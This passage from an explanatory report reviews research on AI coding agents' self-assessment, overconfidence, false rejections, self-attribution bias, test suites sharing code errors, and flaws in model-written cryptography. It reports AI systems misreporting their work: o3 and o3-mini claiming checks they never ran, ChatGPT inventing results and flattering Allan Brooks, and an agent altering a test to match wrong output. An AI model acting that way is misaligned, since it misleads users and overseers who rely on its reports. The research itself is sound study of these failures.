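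The averages don't show how often this happens, because an agent can also become better calibrated by lowering every estimate. GPT-5.2 Codex seems to have done only that. Its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. Platt scaling of its ordinary reviews reduced its ECE to 0.01 without a second prompt, but could not make the estimates better at separating passing patches from failing ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit with token probabilities. For CodeLlama, an older open model, rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, only about 0.1% better than always predicting the overall pass rate.

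The adversarial prompt may also have improved the other two models' discrimination between passing and failing patches. Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on passing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18), so confirming the improvement would require a larger experiment.

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the models' estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two improved the calibration of GPT-5.2 Codex and Opus 4.5, though less than the adversarial prompt did. Taking the higher gave these two models their best AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65, but left their ECE at 0.44 and 0.46. The best method may therefore depend on whether someone wants to choose which patches to inspect first or get a believable percentage.

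Asking several models would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (above or below a 50% chance of success) for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Leniency towards a model's own work can't be the main cause of the high estimates, because Gemini 3 Pro gave higher estimates to GPT-5.2 Codex's patches than to its own.

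### Are models most overconfident where they are weakest?

In psychology, the Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who are worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested for this effect in six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and small open models such as Mistral 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and gave a confidence rating for each answer. They also picked which of two questions they were more confident about, and a rating method from chess turned these choices into a confidence score for each question.

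The weaker models overestimated themselves more, and models in general were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript. This pattern appears whenever a model's stated confidence varies less than its accuracy, so it need not mean that models are especially blind to their weaknesses.

The statistics are weaker evidence than they first appear. The main correlation tables use stated confidence minus the score from the paired comparisons, not confidence minus accuracy, and the difference they use is larger where the models perform better. One table also gives identical correlations and p-values for 37 languages and for six models. Six data points with a rank correlation of 0.775 could not produce the reported p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

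The method also rescales the comparison scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which makes their average a poor measure of how often a model expects to be right. This casts doubt on the suggestion that strong models become underconfident.

Two findings remain, the pattern in the plots of stated confidence and the link with rare languages. Both are plausible, but they come mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The coding agents fit the pattern only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro solved the fewest tasks and was the most overconfident, but Opus 4.5 was less overconfident than GPT-5.2 Codex despite solving fewer tasks.

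### Do models overstate how well they followed instructions?

Programmers often tell a model what its code must do and how to write it, for example which libraries to avoid. A short program can check many constraints of this second kind by searching the code. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 tasks with six constraints each. The models followed ordinary constraints 99.8% of the time and those that Tang had marked in advance as going against a model's habits 90.5% of the time. One web task required the models to keep the styling in a separate file called a CSS Module, but in 17 of 21 runs they wrote it directly into the page code.

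Tang reports that models systematically overestimate their compliance, but the usable evidence is small. Agents running Claude Opus audited the finished code and judged that it met 96.3% of the constraints, compared with 95.0% according to a rule-based checker. Where the two disagreed, the agents were more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. Tang excluded a much larger gap for DeepSeek because it came from a platform fault that had produced 18 identical files.

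Even the small gap may come from errors in the checker. It originally flagged 73 failures in 1,482 checks, a compliance rate of 95.1%. Tang then found that 26 of the 73 were false alarms, which leaves 47 failures and a rate of 96.8%. The 95.0% used in the comparison is close to the uncorrected rate. If it predates the correction, the auditor was slightly too strict on average, not too lenient. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models break constraints that go against their habits, but little evidence that they misjudge whether they did.

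### When models reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected many correct programs. They took over 700 short Python exercises from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. Five models had to say whether the code met the written requirement, without running it. The simplest prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the full prompt required a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

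With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions and 35.9% of the correct MBPP ones. With the full prompt, it rejected 73.2% and 87.9%. On MBPP, the number of incorrect programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none, but the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Since half of the programs were correct, its accuracy on MBPP fell from about 80% to about 56%.

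The full prompt raised the false rejection rate for every model on every collection. Asking only for an explanation raised the rate in eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection and lowered it in six. The size of the effect is uncertain for some models, because the rates changed between runs. When Jin and Chen ran the full prompt again for a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions, up from 36.0% in the first run. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected fewer correct programs in that later run than it had with the simplest prompt, on all three collections. The increases for GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B were much larger and appeared in both runs.

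Jin and Chen sorted models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by the fault alleged. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed broadly that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would show the fault. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Even when a model correctly rejected buggy code under the full prompt, its explanation named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection.

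Some of the false rejections may be defensible. Many MBPP task descriptions are a single sentence, which can be ambiguous, and the reference solution follows only one reading. With the simplest prompt, all five models rejected more correct solutions on MBPP than on HumanEval, where the descriptions are usually more detailed. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model may be marked wrong for a plausible alternative reading.

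Running the code removed many of the false rejections. When a model rejected a program and supplied a correction, a filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed. Averaged over the models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose slightly for most models. These results are probably better than a user could expect in practice, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which every correct solution in the experiment should pass.

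### How a model can be both overconfident and too harsh

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Overconfidence is how far the average estimate exceeds the share of work that is correct, while the false rejection rate is the share of correct work that gets rejected. For example, suppose a reviewer can't tell good patches from bad ones and approves 70% of both. If 30 of 100 patches are correct, it approves 70 and looks very overconfident. If all 100 are correct, it rejects 30 of them and looks too harsh.

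The lower share of correct code in the agent experiment, 22 to 35% compared with 50% for Jin and Chen, can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o had the same error rates as on MBPP under the simplest prompt, it would approve about 22 of 35 correct patches and 2 or 3 of 65 wrong ones, so it would still be too harsh.

The larger difference is probably how easy the wrong code was to recognise. The buggy solutions in the short exercises mostly contained a planted fault, such as a wrong operator, in a function the model could read in full. On HumanEval and MBPP, the three commercial models accepted at most about 11% of them. The wrong patches on SWE-Bench Pro were a model's finished attempts at a hard task. The agent had a chance to fix any mistake it noticed while working, so the mistakes that remained were mostly ones the same model tends to miss. These mistakes could also depend on code elsewhere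 in the repository, as in the OpenLibrary case.

Correct code differed too. A patch in a large project can look complete to a reviewer that does not know which other function matters. With an exercise described in one sentence, the reviewer sees all of the code but has to guess what the author wanted, and it can reject a correct function if it assumes a stricter requirement.

In both experiments, the prompt that directed the model towards faults (the adversarial review in one, the full prompt in the other) made its verdicts less favourable. This improved calibration on SWE-Bench Pro because most patches there were wrong, but it would worsen calibration on tasks where 95% of patches are right. If GPT-5.2 Codex gave the same average estimates on such tasks, they would be 22 percentage points too low in ordinary reviews and 34 points too low in adversarial reviews.

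These explanations remain partly untested because the two experiments used different models and only one asked for probabilities. A direct test would use each prompt to have the same models review both planted bugs and their own failed patches, and would vary the share of correct code.

### Newer models, easier tasks and the chance to run tests

SWE-Bench Pro was hard for the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. Leading models later passed 80.3% of its public tasks. At that rate, a model that gave every patch a 77% chance of being correct, which was Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate, would look well calibrated. The overconfidence gap of 34 to 55 points is therefore specific to those models and tasks, and users can't simply subtract it from any model's estimate.

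The later pass rate also limits how much faulty tests can explain. If some later model can pass about 80% of the tasks, tests that no working patch can pass should affect no more than about 20 of the 100. Suppose that the older models had really solved every one of those. Their success rates would still be at most about 55%, 42% and 47%, well below the averages of 73%, 77% and 61% from the ordinary reviews. (Tests that reject only some working patches could raise these limits.)

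Later experiments on agents mostly found that stated confidence was still too high, but had more favourable results on how well it separates successes from failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave figures above the success rate, though the figures were still useful for ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and 0.86 for an estimate based on records of earlier attempts. An agent's past results on similar tasks may therefore predict success better than its stated confidence in the current attempt.

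*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) let agents run code and write tests, whereas the assessing agents on SWE-Bench Pro and the reviewers of the short exercises could not run tests. The study used 280 chains of 20 programming requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through each chain, with every request starting from the code left by the previous one. Agents submitted their work when they judged a request done. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agents were never told the results.

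By submitting work, an agent in effect claimed that it was correct. When the agents took requests one at a time, that claim was right about 95% of the time. In the chains, the models completed between 66% (Opus 4.8) and 84% (Opus 5.5) of the requests. Errors accumulated because later requests built on code that was already broken, and on average the agents completed only 51% of the chains. Submissions that passed the agents' own tests were only slightly less likely to be wrong. Unfair hidden tests can explain only a small part of the failures in chains, because the agents rarely failed single requests.

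Cuadron and Gupta also had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, review finished implementations without knowing who had written them. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Newer models had become much better at writing code but were still not reliable judges of it, at least on these projects.

External feedback still helped, as the 2023 result would suggest. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures this way, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. When the message didn't name the test, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, by 3 to 9 points.

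## Why do models say they have checked answers that are wrong?

A model that overestimates its own patch may have misread it. But models have also described checks they never ran, and defended those descriptions when users questioned them. Three cases are well documented, and no single cause explains them all.

### A prime number and an imaginary laptop

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave one and claimed to have run primality tests on it, then defended the claim when the user challenged it. The model had no tool for running code, so it could at most have worked through some arithmetic in its written reasoning.

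In 71 transcripts the model claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat, and Transluce counted 352 fabricated justifications. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so the counts don't measure how often ordinary users would have met it. Some users of the released model complained of similar things. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, quotes one who wrote that o3 tried to slip invented information into his email drafts.

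### A factorisation with most of the divisions missing

In an undated blog post, Halstead and Westover describe giving OpenAI's o3-mini a short program that factors a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. They told the model to carry out the program exactly as written and then say whether it had skipped any steps. The number was 6,340,427, and a comment in the program implied that it was prime.

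To show that the number was prime in this way, the model would have had to try every divisor from 2 to 2,518, the last whole number below the square root. The summary of its reasoning suggests that it relied on rough checks, noticed that it had skipped steps, and then decided to tell the user that it had followed the instructions because it was confident of the answer. The answer was wrong, since 6,340,427 = 1861 × 3407, which anyone can check with a calculator.

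Halstead and Westover picked this conversation because the reasoning was so blatant, but they write that the same prompt often produced a false assurance. When they deleted the comment about a prime number, o3-mini still called the number prime almost every time, but it was much less likely to claim it had done a complete search.

They also ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on two earlier OpenAI models. Their table shows that o1 falsely claimed to have followed the program in 123 of 150 runs and o1-preview in 61 of 151. (The percentages in their text, 27% and 6.7%, don't match the table.)

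### Allan Brooks and the formula that broke encryption

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025, describes the 300 hours of conversation that followed over three weeks. ChatGPT told Brooks that his loose ideas about numbers that change over time were a revolutionary theory, and later that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. At first it wrote real programs to attack encryption puzzles, but when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks could not judge the code, and he sent warnings to security agencies at the chatbot's urging.

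He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. ChatGPT reassured him each time. On 13 May, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he asked ChatGPT whether it was sure it was not stuck in a role-playing loop. It replied that it was not role-playing and he had found something real.

Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot Gemini. He first asked a question that he later recognised as leading, and Gemini replied that such a theory, if viable, would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind. On 24 May he opened a new chat, presented the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. Brooks then passed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that its results were invented.

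ChatGPT then made another false claim about its own actions. When Brooks demanded that it report itself, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole transcript, found this so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now do this. OpenAI confirmed that it could not. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

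Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, but the therapist Brooks consulted afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Do newer chatbots still go along?

The New York Times reporters gave excerpts from the Brooks conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both current at the time, and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so going along with the story didn't require three weeks of conversation.

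Later results are mixed. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an experiment from April 2026 by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. They posed as a user who believed reality was a computer simulation, and continued each conversation for up to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro often encouraged the belief. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly resisted it, and became more cautious as the conversation went on.

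*DelusionEval* (August 2026) used 677 conversation histories from real transcripts to measure 16 kinds of behaviour associated with delusional spirals. Models that were newer, larger or reasoned before answering did not consistently do better. Several of the behaviours became more common as the conversation got longer.

Both results can be right, because one covers five models with a single invented user, while the other covers a broader set of real conversations. Some developers appear to have reduced the problem, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. Neither experiment measured how often a chatbot invents a test result, so they are better evidence about agreement with users than about false claims of having checked.

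### Does a model go easy on its own work?

Chat software labels every passage as coming from the user or the model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this label affects how a model judges a piece of work.

They had models write patches for problems from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, and rate how correct the patches were. They compared three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the second, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it within one reply. They compared ratings of the same patch, so a consistent difference had to come from how it was presented.

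In the baseline format, the ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply it wrote it in. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for wrong patches. Khullar and colleagues attribute these figures to Claude Sonnet 4 in their text, but the caption of the matching graph describes ratings of GPT-5's code, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

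The effect on security decisions could be larger. In a second experiment, the researchers planted code comments containing instructions to write something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could manipulate. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but 0 when the same leak appeared as the model's own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

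Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. Average scores usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the baseline prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias was also much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch where the model's own reply would have been. Khullar and colleagues take this to mean that a model recognises its own output in some way. Letting the model reason more before rating the patch did not consistently reduce the bias.

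This is good evidence that the bias exists, because the researchers changed the presentation and held the work constant. Its cause inside the model is still unknown. The bias doesn't appear everywhere. When ten models judged essays they had not written on open-ended ethical questions, three became more lenient and seven became stricter.

The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is also far higher than any Kaddour and colleagues measured on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-bench is older, so models may have seen the real fixes in training, which would make wrong patches easy to spot. The drop in AUROC is therefore more informative than its starting level.

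### Tests that repeat the mistake

An agent may really run its tests and still miss an error, because the tests can contain the same mistake as the code. A model that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year may write a function that accepts 1900, which was not a leap year, and a test that expects that result. The test passes, so the model's statement that it tested the function is true, even though the function is wrong.

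In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found many cases of models saying they had checked answers that were wrong. The cases came from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted a benchmark of 17 programming tasks and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 submissions, 249 gave wrong results on the benchmark's own checks.

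In 71 of those 249 failures (28.5%), the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. For example, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misread a material parameter in a task about how a metal hardens as it deforms. It used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. All its tests passed, but the code failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

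Other weaknesses were more common. In 73.1% of the failures, the agent had tested too narrow a range of cases, and in 70.3% it had relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that wrong output can also have. In 12.0%, it had responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or explaining the result away. Kimi K3 changed a test this way in another task, replacing a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. In a further 6.0%, the agent submitted code it had changed after its last test, so any claim that the tests had passed applied to an earlier version.

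These percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories. Three models labelled each case with access to a correct solution and the benchmark results, which makes the task easier than judging the code alone. Even so, they agreed on the full set of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. Hamdi and colleagues also studied only failures. Agents may test just as narrowly when their code is right, so the percentages don't show how much each weakness increases the risk of an error.

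Earlier work also found that model-written tests miss many errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human solutions each. Three open models wrote 50 tests per problem from the description alone. Many of the tests were invalid. The test suites often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily but did substantially worse on a contest site's official tests.

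Ma, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' tests have the same blind spots as their code. This is plausible, particularly because they also found that models' mistakes resemble each other much more than human mistakes do. But a weak test suite would pass almost any program, whether a person or a model wrote it. The finite element cases are more direct evidence of shared error because the judges could compare the mistake in the code with the mistake in the test.

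Writing more tests of the same kind may not help much. Ma, Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for this. Suppose each of n tests has a probability p of exposing an error, and the average correlation between the tests is ρ. Together they are worth only

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the error is about 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n<sub>eff</sub></sup>. If p is 20%, then 50 independent tests would almost certainly find the error. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 tests are worth fewer than five independent ones and find it about 64% of the time. Even an unlimited number would find it only about 67% of the time.

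The formula assumes that the expected outputs are right, for instance because they come from a correct solution. If a model has misunderstood the task, it may also get the expected outputs wrong, and a test can then reject correct code as well as accept wrong code.

### Scores that make guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers' usual scoring methods teach models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting doubt.

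The o3-mini question shows why a model might guess. About half of the numbers near 6,340,427 that have no prime factor below 100 are prime. A model that ruled out those small factors and then answered "prime" would score about half a point on average, with very little work.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

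p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses four points on average. The model would do better to admit that it doesn't know. RLCR, the training method described earlier, uses a similar idea but makes the model state a probability instead of staying silent.

This arithmetic explains why a model might answer when it is unsure, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model would claim to have done work it skipped. Halstead and Westover offer a conjecture based on how OpenAI trained its reasoning models. Part of that training used a method that *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes as teaching a model the text of written safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. In one phase, Halstead and Westover point out, another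 model scores the answers without seeing the reasoning. That scorer cannot distinguish a model that tried 2,517 divisors from one that only claims to have. If the answer looks right, an honest admission of skipped steps could score lower than a false claim of full compliance.

Halstead and Westover worked out this argument before they found some support for it. They report that OpenAI left this phase out of o1-preview's training, and that o1-preview made about half as many false claims as o1. They acknowledge that the two models may also differ in other ways.

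Another of Halstead and Westover's results fits this explanation less well. They expected the comment about a prime number to make the model more confident of its answer and so increase false claims, as it seemed to do with o3-mini. Two of the prompts they gave to o1 and o1-preview differed only in that comment. o1 made 26 false claims with the comment and 30 without it, and o1-preview made 12 with it and 15 without it. The scoring rule does reward guessing, but the idea that this reward contributes to false claims of checking remains a conjecture. They also consider the simpler possibility that a request to try some 2,500 divisors by hand is so absurd that the model treats it as an invitation to pretend.

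### Agreement with the user

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, read the Brooks transcript for The New York Times. She attributed sycophancy partly to training in which people rate a model's replies, since people tend to like being told they are great. A month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because users complained about its flattery.

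Sycophancy in chatbots is well established. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that the chatbots were highly sycophantic and encouraged users' sense of their own importance. It is harder to show that sycophancy made ChatGPT invent results for Brooks. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for The New York Times, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "take the path of least resistance and just cheat". A model could do that even for a user who hoped the test would fail, so sycophancy may not be the cause.

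Toner also compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has happened in the scene. The comparison fits because, after days of messages about a breakthrough, another confirmation is a likely continuation. Even a new chat with ChatGPT might not have been a fresh start for Brooks, because in February 2025 OpenAI had introduced a feature that carried information from one chat into the next.

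Preventing a chatbot from saying false things would not fully stop it from misleading users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If the chatbot can state only facts, this user is less likely to drift into a false belief, but it can still happen because the chatbot can select facts that support what the user already thinks. A coding agent could mislead in the same way if 19 of its 20 tests passed and it reported only those 19. The mathematical model does not show how often real chatbots do this.

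### Reasoning that is no longer there

Transluce suggested another cause that applies to OpenAI's reasoning models. When a user sends a follow-up question, the model receives the earlier questions and answers but not the reasoning it wrote before answering. So if the user asks how o3 found its prime number, the model's input contains the number and the claim that it was tested, but no record of what o3 did. An accurate reply would be that it cannot tell. A story about running a program on a laptop would also fit the conversation, and the model's training data probably contains many such explanations from human programmers.

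This is also a conjecture, and it could explain only the replies to follow-up questions, not why o3 first claimed to have run a test or why o3-mini gave a false account in the same reply as its reasoning. Researchers could test it by asking the same follow-up question with and without the earlier reasoning in the conversation. If the missing reasoning causes the fabrications, they should be rarer when the reasoning is included.

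### Is it worth asking again?

A user who doubts an answer can ask "are you sure?", put the question to the same model in a new conversation, or ask a different model. How much each helps depends on what went wrong.

| Possible cause | "Are you sure?" in the same chat | Same model, new chat | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards its own work (demonstrated) | The work still appears as the model's own | Avoids most of the effect | Avoids most of the effect |
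| Tests that share the code's error (demonstrated) | The misreading is still in the conversation | The model may misread the task again | Helps if the second model reads the task differently |
| Rewards for guessing (effect on claims of checking conjectured) | Repeating the claim costs the model nothing | May produce another guess | May have had similar training |
| Agreement with the user (demonstrated, but its role in invented checks is uncertain) | The user's hopes are still in the conversation | Helps if the question is neutral | Helps if the question is neutral |
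| Missing reasoning (conjectured) | The model has to reconstruct what it did | Nothing to reconstruct, if the user asks about the answer itself | Nothing to reconstruct, if the user asks about the answer itself |

"Are you sure?" is the weakest of these. Brooks asked versions of it more than 50 times, and the reassurance gave him no new evidence because nothing outside the conversation had changed. A reversal may be no more informative, since a model that tends to agree with its user may change its answer because the question suggests the user wants a different one. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments abandoned many right answers when asked to review them. It is more useful to ask for a witness, such as a failing input, or for the log of the test run.

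Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, and Khullar and colleagues recommend it to developers who use a model to monitor its own actions. The user should paste in the work and the original requirements but leave out the earlier discussion and any hint of the hoped-for answer. Brooks's two conversations with Gemini suggest that the wording matters a great deal, though they were not a controlled comparison. But a new conversation does not make a model a good judge. The agents that reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues had not written them in the same conversation, and they were still badly overconfident.

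A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. The three models in that experiment made mostly the same wrong predictions before starting work, so their agreement would have given a user false confidence.

Hamdi and colleagues had one model write code and a second model write tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but could not see its source code or the first model's conversation, so it was less likely to copy the first model's misreading of the task. The tester also decided when the program was ready to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong, compared with 10 of 85 when the roles were reversed. When each model worked alone, with a single attempt and without running any code, Astra failed 15 times out of 85 and Fable 11 times.

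The arrangement therefore seems to have helped Astra much more than Fable. Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may have come from that ability. In one task, though, the separate tester clearly helped. Fable's first program matched a known exact solution to within about 10<sup>−11</sup>, which would have looked like convincing proof that it worked. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and its tests led Fable to correct two errors that the first check had missed.

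## Can a model tell whether code is secure?

Hamdi and colleagues' agents wrote tests that compared a program's output with the correct output. Tests like these can't reveal security flaws that leave the output correct, and many flaws do. To judge security, a model has to detect problems that can remain even when code compiles and passes its tests.

### Encryption that works but leaks

*Authenticated encryption* hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. Two common methods, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, take a secret key and a *nonce*, a number that the program must use only once with that key. They use the key and nonce to compute a stream of bits called the keystream, then combine it with the message by exclusive or (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the message.

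Suppose the first byte of the keystream is 200. The letter A, which computers store as 65, becomes 65 ⊕ 200 = 137. If the program reuses the nonce for a second message that begins with B, stored as 66, the keystream is the same and the result is 66 ⊕ 200 = 138. An eavesdropper who sees both results can compute 137 ⊕ 138 = 3, which equals 65 ⊕ 66 because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper guesses that the first message began with A, they get 65 ⊕ 3 = 66, which is B, without knowing the key. With AES-256-GCM, a reused nonce can also let an attacker forge messages.

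A programmer would normally test encryption code by encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original. A careful one would also check that decryption fails with the wrong key or an altered message. A program that uses the same nonce every time passes all these tests. Encrypting one message twice and checking that the results differ would expose the flaw, but only someone who knows not to reuse a nonce would think of that test. Even that test would miss a program that numbers its nonces from zero each time it starts.

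In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder write 240 programs that use these two methods. Only 56 compiled. Rust's compiler checks that a nonce has the right length but not that it is new. Elsayed and colleagues examined the 56 programs with CodeQL, a widely used static analyser (a tool that looks for faults in code without running it), and with their own analyser for cryptographic mistakes.

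They report vulnerabilities in 32 of the 56 programs, or 57%, but only two programs had critical flaws. All 32 contained a shortcut that makes the program stop if encryption or decryption fails. An attacker could use it to crash a server with a malformed message, but the shortcut is common in short demonstration programs. Of the two programs with critical flaws, one used the text "an example very very secret key." as its key, and the other generated a good random nonce but then encrypted with it twice. The analyser may have missed other flaws, because it had caught only 14 of 18 known ones in a trial.

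Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program with the reused nonce. Its instructions were to first name the method's most critical security requirement and explain how to generate nonces securely. Only four programs written with that prompt compiled, too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the case shows that a model can break a rule in its code even after being asked directly about it.

CodeQL missed both critical flaws. Its only two warnings were false alarms about a program that filled an array with zeros and then overwrote them with random bytes before using the array.

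### Does it help to ask for secure code?

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programming tasks involving cryptography and worded each one in three ways. In the neutral wording, they asked for production-ready code. In the secure wording, they demanded good practice and ruled out known mistakes, and in the insecure wording, they suggested a plausible shortcut, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility. Seven models answered every prompt five times in Python, and GPT-4o judged whether each program contained any of 58 types of flaw.

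GPT-4o found at least one flaw in 76.9% of the programs written with the insecure wording, 74.2% with the neutral wording and 71.7% with the secure wording. The effect varied by model. The rate for GPT-5.1 fell from 77.1% with the insecure wording to 64.0% with the secure wording, but the rate for GPT-5.1 Codex rose from 65.3% to 73.7%. Manolov and colleagues suggest that a secure wording often removes the flaw it names but leaves others. For example, a model told to avoid a fixed nonce may comply but derive the key from a password in a way that makes the password easy to guess.

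The overall rates are high partly because one flaw of any severity is enough to classify a program as vulnerable, and the judge normally counts a missing protection as a flaw. The judge can also find more to criticise in longer programs, which may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate (89.1%) and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, had the lowest (56.0%).

Security advice can also break a program. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task that asks for a function to store a user's values in the header of a web server's response. In five attempts, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B never checked for line breaks, which an attacker could use to add extra header lines. All five versions still passed the functional tests. When the model also received descriptions of relevant weaknesses, it did check for line breaks,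 but in four of five attempts it also rejected ordinary language settings such as "en-US, en;q=0.9", which the function needed to accept.

### Reasoning that mentions security

Al Mamun and Uddin used CWEval, a benchmark that runs both functional and security tests on each program. Of the working programs that four open models wrote from a plain prompt, 29.2% failed the security tests.

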